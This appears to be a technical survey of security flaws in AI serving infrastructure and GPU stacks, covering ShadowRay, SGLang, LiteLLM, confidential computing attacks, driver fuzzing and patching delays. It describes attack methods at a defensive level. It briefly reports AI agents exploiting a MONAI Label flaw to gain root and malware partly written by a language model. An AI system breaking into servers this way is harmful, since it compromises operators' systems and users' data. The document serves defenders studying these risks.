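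In November 2026, another memory error became public in llama.cpp's service for sharing a model's work among machines. It was very similar to the one the developers had already fixed. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the service skipped its bounds check when it received a request to copy data into a tensor with no elements, so the copy overwrote other memory. The flaw, CVE-2026-137567, scores 9.8, and build b12658 fixes it.

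### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs through a web interface, the Jobs API. In the set-up that attackers exploited, the API required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run any program on the cluster.

The first known attacks began in September 2023, according to MITRE's *ShadowRay*, and hit organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharmaceuticals and other sectors. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, reported thousands of compromised servers. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials and data.

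*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a larger campaign by different attackers, which Oligo observed in November 2025. The attackers submitted a job that retrieved a list of the cluster's machines from Ray, then used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on each one, so they didn't need another flaw to spread. They limited their mining software to about 60% of the processors so that the owner's work would continue and nobody would investigate. They were especially interested in clusters with A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. On one such cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the miner was using them.

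The attackers' programs searched for other groups' miners, shut them down and blocked their connections. Comments in the code suggest that a language model wrote some of it. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account that distributed the software, but the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub removed that copy a week later, they replaced it the same day. Toyama (2026) reports in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* that established botnets (networks of hijacked machines) were using the same weakness by January 2026.

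### Was the missing login a flaw?

Ray's developers dispute that CVE-2023-48022 is a vulnerability. They designed Ray for a strictly controlled network, and their documentation tells operators to enforce security outside the cluster. On this view, the interface works as intended, because Ray is meant to run users' programs. Apache TVM's developers take the same position on their remote-execution server.

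MITRE and NVD nevertheless list it as a vulnerability. A missing login has the same effect on an exposed cluster whether or not the developers intended it. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. That count includes researchers' decoys, and only some of the servers were confirmed vulnerable, but the increase suggests that many operators missed or ignored the developers' warning.

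The developers are right that a well-isolated cluster is safe. But because of the dispute, no version of Ray fixed the flaw when Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote. A scanner could report it, but operators had to change their network because updating Ray wouldn't solve the problem. A login by default would have protected people who never read the security guide, but it would have meant some extra set-up for everyone else.

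AMD's Device Metrics Exporter, a monitoring tool for ROCm systems, reports the temperature, memory use and power consumption of data-centre GPUs. It relies on a service that can also change the GPUs' settings. AMD (2026) confirmed that the tool exposed this service on all network interfaces by default, without requiring a login. An attacker on the network could have changed the settings and possibly made the GPUs unusable.

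AMD argued, much as Ray's developers do, that data centres usually have firewalls that reduce the practical risk. But it accepted the flaw reported by two researchers at DigitalOcean as valid (CVE-2026-0481) and fixed it in versions 1.4.1.2 for ROCm 7.1 and 1.4.0.1 for ROCm 7.0. The flaw affects only the Debian package, not the Docker or Kubernetes versions. AMD advises people on older releases to isolate the tool or put it behind a firewall.

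Although this flaw scores 9.2, it is much less serious than the SGLang and vLLM flaws with similar scores, because AMD expects a high impact on availability but no loss of confidential data.

### Confirmed attacks in 2026

In the clearest case, described in NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers and then reached other systems. The intruder downloaded account details of about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. The logs contained two customers' access keys. On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests the server was processing, including some customers had sent in a confidential mode.

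NEAR AI did not name the flaw. It reported the problem to the SGLang project, which suggests it believed the developers didn't know about it. The flaw may have been another unpickling error, but NEAR AI's account would fit almost any flaw that lets an attacker run code.

Attackers also exploited MONAI Label, a server that helps medical researchers annotate scans with AI. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reports that a flaw let anyone write a file anywhere on the server without logging in. An attacker can often use this to run code by replacing a file that the server will later execute. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents used the flaw to get a root shell, and that CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Suriq lists versions up to 0.8.5 as affected and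 recommends 0.8.8.

LiteLLM, the library whose package attackers tampered with in March, can also run as a gateway that holds a company's keys for many AI services. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 public gateways accepted a default master key or required no login. A flaw in one part of LiteLLM let an attacker start a session with any made-up token, and another flaw let a logged-in user run code as root. Wiz set up decoy gateways and recorded attackers stealing credentials and installing mining software on them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). The decoys show that attackers are looking for these gateways, but not how many real ones they have broken into.

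### How the causes compare

| Cause | Examples | What the attacker needs | What removes the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | Pickled model files, ShadowMQ, LMCache | One message, or a file that someone loads | A format that stores only data |
| Missing authentication | Ray, AMD's metrics exporter | A network connection to the service | A login that is on by default |
| Memory errors | vLLM's video flaw, llama.cpp | A crafted request and often a leaked address | A separate repair for each error |

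Several of these flaws have more than one cause. ShadowMQ required both pickle and a connection without a login, so removing pickle or requiring a login would have stopped a stranger from running code. Removing pickle is the better repair, because an attacker who has broken into one machine in a cluster may also have its keys. But replacing pickle with JSON isn't enough if the server still accepts commands from anyone, because a stranger can then do whatever those commands allow, which in Ray's case includes running arbitrary code.

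Exploiting a memory error takes more skill than running code through a malicious pickle or a Ray job, because an attacker who gets an address wrong will probably crash the server. That may be why the confirmed attacks with a known cause, on Ray and MONAI Label, exploited missing logins and missing checks rather than memory corruption. Another possible explanation is that skilled attackers leave fewer traces than someone who installs mining software on a hundred machines.

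An operator can reduce the danger from all of these causes by keeping internal ports off public networks. This wouldn't have stopped the attack through vLLM's video input, because a public service has to accept requests from its customers. The operator can also limit the damage by running the server without root privileges and keeping other systems' credentials off the machine. But an attacker who takes over the server can still try to exploit a flaw in the GPU's kernel driver, even from inside a container.

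## What does confidential computing on GPUs protect?

Confidential computing protects a customer's data and model from the machine's operator, who can normally read a virtual machine's memory. On an AI server, that memory holds prompts, answers and the model's weights. NVIDIA describes theft of the weights by the hardware's owner as the biggest risk for companies that supply models.

Confidential computing does not protect the host or its other customers from a hostile guest, so they still need ordinary isolation. It also does not guarantee that the guest keeps running, since the host can always switch it off.

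### NVIDIA's design, step by step

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the machine also needs a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which protect virtual machines from the host. NVIDIA recommends AMD's stronger version, SEV-SNP, which also guards against tampering with memory.

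Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, give the most detailed outside account of how the H100 does this:

1. The processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the host never receives. The host passes the GPU through to this virtual machine, which runs the GPU driver.
2. The GPU boots securely. A security processor on the card checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) before starting it, so the host can't substitute its own firmware.
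3. The driver and the GSP agree on a secret and derive 44 session keys from it, with separate keys for different routes and directions.
4. A firewall on the card hides most control registers from the host and blocks its access to a protected region, which can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory.
5. The GPU produces signed evidence of its identity, firmware and settings. This is called attestation. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

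The processor signs similar evidence about the virtual machine. A customer can keep a model encrypted and release the decryption key into the virtual machine only after a key server has checked the evidence.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts data with a session key and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it inside its protected region. The host can read only encrypted data from the buffer, and the GPU detects any change or repeated message. When the customer stops using the GPU, it wipes its memory and keys before anyone else can use it.

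Data inside the H100's protected region is not encrypted. NVIDIA relies on the firewall to protect it, and its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package to probe the connection to its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell does encrypt the GPU's memory.

### Examining a mostly closed system

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, modified NVIDIA's open kernel driver to record messages and the use of keys, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The rest of NVIDIA's system, including the CUDA driver, is closed, so they also replaced a standard encryption library with their own version to see when the CUDA driver encrypted something.

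To test the firewall, researchers read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's register space from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do.

They then examined six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Route | What is protected | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
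| Commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Message sizes, counters and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Timing that distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory faults | The reports | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified Virtual Memory | Commands, by encryption or signature | Queue positions and completion signals of the set-up channel |
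| Memory wiping | Commands, against changes only | The commands themselves, and their completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Probably encrypted, but the code is closed | Unknown |

The researchers recovered no prompts, weights or session keys. They concluded that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". For example, the host can find the GSP's message queue by searching memory for a page whose first entry is the page's own address. It can then guess the type of command in a message from its size. It might also make the system repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the queue positions.

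The exposed message sizes deserve more attention because GPUBreach corrupted the kernel driver by raising the slot count recorded in a GSP message. A malicious host can also change that count in confidential mode. Neither group reports trying this attack on a confidential virtual machine, so it is unclear whether the driver would reject the message in time.

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting these fields too. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA but did not publish a reply from the company.

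### What the customer still has to trust

The driver inside the virtual machine negotiates the session keys and passes some of them to the CUDA software. Anyone who takes over the virtual machine's kernel can therefore get the keys and the unencrypted data.

The customer also has to trust NVIDIA's closed firmware. A valid signature proves that the firmware came from NVIDIA but doesn't rule out bugs. NVIDIA also controls the root certificate, the list of revoked certificates and the reference values, so the reliability of attestation depends on how well the company protects its signing keys.

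Finally, this protection also depends on the CPU. If an attacker can read the virtual machine's memory or forge the CPU's attestation evidence, even a perfectly secure GPU won't protect the data. Recent attacks have concentrated on the CPU.

### TEE.fail and DDRop

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that became public in October 2025. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. They place a device between the processor and a memory module to record the encrypted traffic. The researchers built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

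Intel's server processors always produce the same ciphertext when they encrypt the same value at the same address. This let the researchers tell which table entries a signing program read, and the order of those reads revealed the program's secret key. They stole the key that one fully updated Intel machine uses to certify its attestation evidence, which let them sign false evidence for any virtual machine.

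The researchers then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. Two applications accepted the combined processor and GPU evidence, although the researchers were running them without any protection. The attack worked because the applications relied on the processor's evidence to establish that the GPU report came from the same machine. It did not involve breaking the GPU or stealing NVIDIA's keys.

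*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a device that makes a physical attack easier to carry out. The device makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. Its parts cost $159, and it runs at the memory's normal speed. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and, with control of the host, can do the rest through software.

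The researchers used this on Intel TDX to give a malicious virtual machine the attestation measurement of a trusted one. Under Intel's default memory-integrity mode, they could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success. They did not test GPUs, but a confidential virtual machine keeps its GPU session keys in its memory, so an attacker who can read that memory could probably decrypt the GPU's traffic too.

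Intel (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat TEE.fail as out of scope because it requires physical access, and AMD plans no mitigation. This is a consistent engineering position, but it leaves a large gap in protection for customers who bought the technology to avoid having to trust the operator. The danger is greatest in blockchain networks that let strangers join with their own servers. A large cloud company can control access to its buildings, but its technicians and suppliers could still get physical access to the hardware.

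Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. They suggest that customers verify a server's location or accept only processors known to be in secure buildings.

### Attacks that need no physical access

The attack in *Mior* (2026) is more worrying for ordinary cloud customers because it uses only software. An attacker who controls the host changes the routing inside an AMD processor, so that its security processor reads from and writes to a device under the attacker's control instead of main memory. The security processor's start-up checks succeed, but the table that records who owns each page of memory remains uninitialised. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor, so the objection about physical access doesn't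 apply.

A connection can also end at the wrong machine even if the attestation evidence is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A customer may check evidence from a legitimate server while an attacker silently redirects the encrypted connection to a compromised server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, affects services including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

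### Which attacks would it stop?

If an attacker exploits a bug in the host's GPU driver and takes over the host's kernel, confidential computing should stop them from reading a customer's confidential virtual machine, because its memory is encrypted and the GPU's firewall keeps the host out. It should also stop an intruder who logs in to the hypervisor with stolen administrator rights. Either attacker can still shut the virtual machine down, and on a vulnerable AMD server they could try an attack like Mior.

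If several users run jobs in one confidential virtual machine, one of them could exploit a bug in the guest's driver, become root there and read everyone's data. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is already inside the protected area. Attestation can help a little by identifying the driver version, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to a virtual machine with a driver known to be vulnerable.

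Confidential computing also doesn't stop a malicious model file. If the model server loads an unsafe format, the file's code runs inside the virtual machine with the server's permissions and can read the decrypted prompts. Attestation records what software started but doesn't prevent that software from loading something malicious later. NEAR AI's intruder could likewise have watched requests that customers sent in a confidential mode.

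### What it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how much confidential computing slows down a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. Each workload ran on the same machine with protection on and off.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, SGLang as shipped, without CUDA Graphs | 35–39% |
| One GPU, with full CUDA Graphs and patches | Under 1% |
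| Four GPUs serving a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs serving the same model | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic; the slowdown comes from communication. Launching one GPU program took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the command has to travel through an encrypted channel. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 launches, protection made the step take 2.41 times as long. With CUDA Graphs, which submitted all the launches together, it took only 1.04 times as long. CUDA Graphs help training less because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data with each other.

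In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that with confidential computing on, matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but model serving lost 13% to 27% of its throughput. They attribute most of the loss to slow transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU, which can't run in parallel as they normally would.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. That is realistic for a carefully tuned server, but an operator who turns the feature on without tuning could lose a third of normal performance. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies have an interest in the technology's success, which makes their employees' less flattering figures especially credible.

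### Current support

In August 2025, NVIDIA supported confidential mode for single Hopper, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). Every mode it listed assigned whole GPUs to one virtual machine, without the vGPU manager. For eight Hopper GPUs together, it offered Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the traffic between them, as Asad and Grunseid's tests confirm.

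The next step is to let the GPU access a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, without a staging buffer. This needs support from the processor, the GPU and the operating system. Linux 6.19 added the first parts in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers. NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, according to VentureBeat. It extends protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

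AMD already supplies processors with SEV-SNP, which can host NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. It is also developing SEV-TIO, which would give trusted devices direct access to a protected virtual machine. It is unclear whether AMD's own Instinct GPUs have an equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode. A customer who rents one should ask for attestation evidence from the GPU itself, because evidence from an AMD processor doesn't show that the GPU is protected. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A company that runs its models on several kinds of chip may therefore be unable to offer the same protection on all of them.

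## How is the stack being hardened, and does it work?

Some of the hardening works. Automated tests have found serious driver bugs, and developers have stopped some attacks by removing the features attackers relied on. Other measures, such as rewriting drivers in a safer programming language, are promising but too new to judge by results. The number of known flaws is rising fast.

### From five flaws to 114

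NVIDIA's driver bulletin of 28 January 2026 listed five flaws. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA security bulletin for January 2026 reveals new GPU driver security issues* (2026) reports that three were in the display driver, one on Linux and two on Windows. The May bulletin had 14 flaws according to TechRadar, or 15 according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026). The September bulletin had 114, 98 of them in the display driver.

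The worst of the 114 flaws, CVE-2026-47574, is in the vGPU manager for Linux and scored 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). Under CVSS 3.1, only a flaw that can be exploited over a network can score that high. HardverFokusz.hu's totals and Security NEXT's display-driver figures together imply that 14 of the 16 flaws in the vGPU software, which separates virtual machines, were high or critical, a larger share than the display driver's 63 of 98.

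Before the September bulletin, NVIDIA had published several other advisories in August, some of them for critical flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Adobe and Nvidia Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities*).

Neither Security NEXT nor HardverFokusz.hu gives a cause for the rise. Worse code is unlikely to be the main cause, because the driver is large and old, and a few months of new code could hardly account for so many flaws. People are probably searching harder. AI may be helping them, but for this bulletin that is a guess. NVIDIA may also have collected many fixes for one release.

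Each entry in a bulletin is a flaw that NVIDIA has fixed, so a high total is partly good news. But many of these flaws had probably been in the driver for years, and when so many are found suddenly, others likely remain.

### Why GPU drivers are hard to fuzz

Fuzzing has found thousands of bugs in the Linux kernel, mostly in common parts such as networking and file systems. GPU drivers have had less attention. NVIDIA's driver has about 1.25 million lines of code, AMD's has 250,000, and the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, has 90,000.

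Random ioctls rarely get far into such a driver because it assigns each resource a number, called a handle, and immediately rejects later calls that don't include the right handles. NVIDIA's user-space libraries make these calls correctly, but they are closed-source, so fuzzer developers can't learn the rules by reading the code. The driver also needs a GPU to respond to it, so testing on many machines at once would normally require many GPUs.

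Jung, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Moneta*, avoided much of this by starting from a driver that was already in use:

1. They ran ordinary GPU applications in a virtual machine with a real card, and saved snapshots of the whole virtual machine along the way. Each snapshot included the driver's valid handles.
2. They copied the snapshots to a server without a GPU, where software imitated the card's replies.
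3. From each snapshot, they repeated some of the application's next calls and then tried altered ones. The server ran 128 copies at once.

In 24 hours, this reached 17,115 blocks of code in NVIDIA's driver, compared with about 7,600 without the snapshots. The gain on AMD's driver was only about 7%.

Four of the five bugs that Jung and colleagues found in NVIDIA's driver appeared only with snapshots. One snapshot was taken after an application had made 9,441 system calls, and one more ioctl with three valid handles made the driver write past the end of a buffer. The cause was an integer overflow. A calculated size was too large to store and wrapped round to a small number, so the driver reserved too little memory. NVIDIA rated this bug and a similar one as high severity. The researchers confirmed every bug on a machine with a real card, because the imitation GPU could have produced false alarms.

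*StepStone*, by Zou, Pu and colleagues, instead fuzzes the driver through the closed libraries, which make the ioctls. CUDA's library has more than 400 documented functions. Language models used the documentation to describe each function for a fuzzer, including its permitted values and which other functions' results it needs. The fuzzer then called the functions in many combinations, and NVIDIA's library translated the calls into valid requests to the driver. The descriptions for four libraries cost about $1,200. In day-long tests, StepStone reached two to four times as much driver code as earlier tools.

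| System | Real GPU needed while fuzzing | Time per driver | New bugs in NVIDIA's driver | AMD's | Arm Mali's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moneta | No | 24 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| StepStone | Yes | 7 days | 11 | 0 | 0 |

StepStone's result doesn't show that AMD's driver is safer than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's driver is five times as large, and Zou and colleagues tested it on a server with eight GPUs but had only one AMD card. Also, three of the 11 bugs were only internal warnings.

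Four of the other eight were use-after-frees. One of these could let a program map any page of physical memory into its own address space, though Zou and colleagues worked this out from the code and did not build an exploit.

### What fuzzing prevents, and what it misses

Fuzzers find real bugs, and vendors fix them. AMD credits Jung's group with finding three flaws in its Linux driver. AMD fixed them for data-centre GPUs in August 2024, almost seven months before it announced them. The flaws' severity scores were between 4.4 and 5.5, so the fixes probably prevented crashes more than takeovers.

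Both systems have limits. NVIDIA's libraries may reject bad arguments before they reach the driver, so StepStone can miss a flaw that an attacker would trigger by sending an ioctl directly. Its developers recommend using it alongside direct ioctl fuzzing. Jung and colleagues left out attacks from the GPU's side, such as GPUBreach's false messages to the driver. A fuzzer could also have found the null-pointer fault in Quarkslab's attack, but it would probably have missed the stale pointer that the crash left behind, because fuzzers usually restart the machine after a crash.

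The best evidence that hardening can keep bugs from coming back comes from graphics drivers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes GraphicsFuzz, a fuzzer that found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver its developers tested. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz in 2018 and applied the method to the conformance tests for Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics and computing. When the fuzzer found a bug in an approved driver, engineers reduced it to a small example and added that to the tests. They also added hundreds of tests for code that the suite had not reached.

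Drivers must pass these tests to count as conformant, so a conformant driver can't have exactly the same bugs again, though it can still have slightly different ones. The suite tests Vulkan but not CUDA or ROCm. The failed repairs of GEM_CHANGE_HANDLE showed that the Linux kernel would also benefit from more regression testing of this kind.

### Opening the source code

NVIDIA open-sourced its kernel modules in 2022 and planned for them to eventually replace the closed version. Access to the source code has helped defenders. Jung's and Zou's groups both needed it to compile the driver with added checks that report a bad memory access as it happens.

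Publishing the code doesn't prevent bugs, and attackers can read it too. NVIDIA's firmware and user-space libraries remain closed, so outsiders can't read their source code.

### Moving work into the GPU's firmware

On recent NVIDIA cards, the GPU System Processor (GSP) handles much of what the kernel driver once did. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, the GSP's firmware now contains most of the hardware's internal details, and the host driver sends it commands through a queue. This can make the host driver smaller and easier to review.

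But moving code into firmware may move its bugs there too. Security NEXT reports that some of September's 98 display-driver flaws were in firmware. The firmware is closed-source and has access to all GPU memory, so a flaw there can be as dangerous to other customers' data as one in the kernel driver. The driver also has to read the firmware's replies safely, and GPUBreach gained root access because the driver did not. The security benefit of this change is plausible but not yet proven.

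### Removing the risky feature

Removing a feature has a clearer effect. When Linux developers disabled GEM_CHANGE_HANDLE, every exploit for its race condition stopped working on updated machines, including any unpublished variants. NVIDIA likewise blocked two container escapes by no longer mounting an image's compatibility libraries by default.

Developers can remove a feature only if users can manage without it. NVIDIA can't remove the ioctls that allocate memory, since every CUDA program needs them. Users may also ask for a replacement, which can have flaws of its own, as NVIDIAScape showed.

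A driver can also keep an ioctl but limit who may call it. This would suit debugging and administrative functions, which ordinary GPU programs don't need.

### Writing drivers in Rust

The programming language Rust can prevent many memory errors. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it or let two threads change the same data without coordination. Rust also checks that array accesses stay within bounds while the program runs. Most existing drivers are written in C, which does none of this automatically.

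Nova is an open-source Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs from the RTX 20 series onwards. Its core controls the hardware and communicates with the firmware, and a separate part provides the usual Linux graphics interface. The project is advancing but unfinished:

- In August 2026, code for the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100, entered the project, according to 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026).
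- Ježek, in *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3*, reports further changes to Nova for that kernel version, along with updates to Tyr, a Rust driver for Mali GPUs.
- In October, Krummrich and Hubbard (2026), in *Nova*, presented it as a driver still under development.
- Part of its support for virtual GPUs is going into Linux 7.5, and the rest will not arrive before 7.6, according to Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*.

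Nova's virtual GPU support could be its most useful contribution to cloud security. The host would run only Nova's core and a small driver that creates virtual GPUs through the firmware, while each guest would run the rest. A hostile guest would then have less host software to attack than with NVIDIA's current vGPU manager.

Rust would probably have prevented many of September's flaws, since their causes included out-of-bounds access and use-after-free. But several kinds of flaw would remain:

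- **Missing permission checks.** Flaws such as CVE-2026-24190 are not memory errors, so Rust's rules don't catch them.
- **Errors in the surrounding C code.** Nova uses the shared graphics framework that contained the GEM_CHANGE_HANDLE race, so it would probably have been exposed.
- **Errors in "unsafe" Rust.** Drivers need some operations that the compiler can't check, such as direct access to hardware.
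- **Firmware flaws.** Nova depends on the same closed GSP firmware as NVIDIA's existing driver.

Rust's run-time checks can also turn an overflow into a crash. That is much better than giving an attacker control of the kernel, but it still interrupts everyone on the machine.

Probably few people have used Nova for real work yet, so its record can't show how many bugs Rust prevents. It is also unclear when Nova will run CUDA programs, which most AI services on NVIDIA cards need. Delgado (2026), in *Este desarrollador se ha propuesto jubilar los drivers de NVIDIA en Linux*, describes an unofficial Rust driver that Eric Hartford built with AI and that keeps CUDA compatibility. But it is experimental, and its selling points are speed and freedom from NVIDIA's software restrictions rather than security.

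A more radical design takes away drivers' privileges, on the assumption that drivers will have bugs. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) ran a GPU driver outside the kernel and isolated it using CHERI, a processor technology that attaches limits to each pointer and enforces them in hardware. This slowed GPU computing by 6% on average and by 37% in the worst case. The average slowdown is low enough to be practical, but the design needs processors with CHERI, which today's GPU servers don't have.

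### Limiting who can reach the driver

Operators can block some attacks without waiting for better drivers by withholding the GPU's device files from programs. A program that can't open those files can't send ioctls to the driver, which stops Quarkslab's attack and the attacks on AMD's driver at the first step. Underhill (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*, recommends limiting or disabling GPU access on systems that don't need it. Underhill presents no measurements, but the benefit follows from how the attacks work.

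The operator can also choose which files to expose, and filtered runtimes such as gVisor restrict the individual ioctls as well.

None of this helps much against a customer who rents a GPU, because using the GPU requires access to the driver. The provider can instead give each customer a whole machine, so an attacker who gains root access through the driver finds only their own data there.

Dedicated machines stop more of the known attacks than any other single measure. LeftoverLocals, the spying across GPU partitions, and GPUBreach's theft of keys all required the attacker to share a card with the victim. Dedicated machines prevent that sharing, so the case for them is stronger than a general recommendation and doesn't depend on an experiment.

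An attacker could still use credentials stored on a dedicated machine to reach other customers' systems, as at DigitalOcean. A dedicated machine also doesn't protect a company from a malicious model file that it loads itself, or from its own provider. Protection from the provider would require confidential computing.

As with pass-through, the main drawback is the cost for small jobs. Partitions are cheaper but less reliable. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists a flaw in which an unsafe default setting could corrupt data or hang the GPU when someone changes its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions. A sensible compromise is to share machines within one company but not between companies.

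### How long fixes take to arrive

A fix protects a machine only after someone has installed it. The dates around NVIDIA's 2026 bulletins give some idea of the delays before that is even possible:

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA releases a Windows GeForce driver with the May fixes | 3 weeks before the bulletin |
| Dassault Systèmes certifies drivers with the January fixes | 13 days after the bulletin |
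| Scanner checks appear for fixed Amazon Linux packages (January flaws) | 21 days after |
| HP publishes its notice about the January flaws | 40 days after |

TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* dates the GeForce driver to 28 April, so people who update routinely had the fixes before NVIDIA announced the flaws. The public record of NVIDIA's January bulletin gives the date of the scanner checks, and Vulners' *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver January 2026 Security Update* (2026) gives HP's date.

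Certification can also delay fixes. Dassault Systèmes certifies particular drivers for its engineering software, as its *January 2026* (2026) notice shows. A customer who uses only certified drivers would have waited almost two weeks for the January fixes. Linux distributions also have to prepare their own packages. ZeroPath, a security company, reported that SUSE still listed two of its NVIDIA driver packages as affected after NVIDIA had released the May fixes.

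These dates show when fixes became available, not when cloud companies installed them. A cloud company could be faster, because it can take drivers directly from NVIDIA, or slower, because it has thousands of busy machines to update.

### Updating without losing a long job

To replace the kernel driver, an administrator has to stop every program using the GPU, then reload the driver or restart the machine. This is a nuisance for a model server and a bigger problem for a training job that runs for weeks on many machines.

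A company that runs copies of a model on several servers can update one server at a time while the others answer requests. Training jobs usually rely on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and its training state. A job can stop for the update and resume from the last checkpoint, losing only the work done since then. Even a short pause on a large cluster leaves many expensive GPUs idle, so the operator has a reason to put off the update.

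CRIU, the tool that saves running programs to disk, could help operators install security fixes sooner because a program wouldn't need its own checkpointing code. But AMD's support for CRIU introduced both the GEM_CHANGE_HANDLE race and the unchecked event number, and has needed several security fixes.

Some operators wonder whether to update at all. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, an operator who runs GPU servers for a financial customer asks whether the May fix is mandatory on a network with no outside connection. The operator had no NVIDIA support contract, and Dell had referred the question to NVIDIA. Isolation makes an attack less likely because outsiders can't easily get in. But CVE-2026-24187 is a local flaw, so a dishonest employee or a malicious model file could still exploit it. The update can reasonably wait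 for planned maintenance if only trusted staff use the servers and they check what they bring in.

### Old drivers and old cards

NVIDIA maintains several driver branches so that customers can get security fixes without moving to a completely new version, but it regularly retires branches. The January flaw in the Linux driver affected branches R590, R580, R570 and R535, according to Underhill. In May, the branches with fixes were R595, R580 and R535, according to OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) and ZeroPath. By December, the branches with fixes were R580, R595 and R620.

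Operators who had chosen R570 or R535 for stability therefore had to change branch within the year to keep receiving fixes. The new branch may behave differently, so they have to test it with every important application before switching. That testing is easier to schedule before a branch expires than to rush through after an urgent bulletin.

NVIDIA has ended regular driver releases for its older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations but plans security updates through 2028, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026). These generations include Tesla data-centre cards, some of which still do useful AI work. Nova, the Rust driver, will not support them, and after 2028 their owners may have to replace the cards or keep untrusted users off them.
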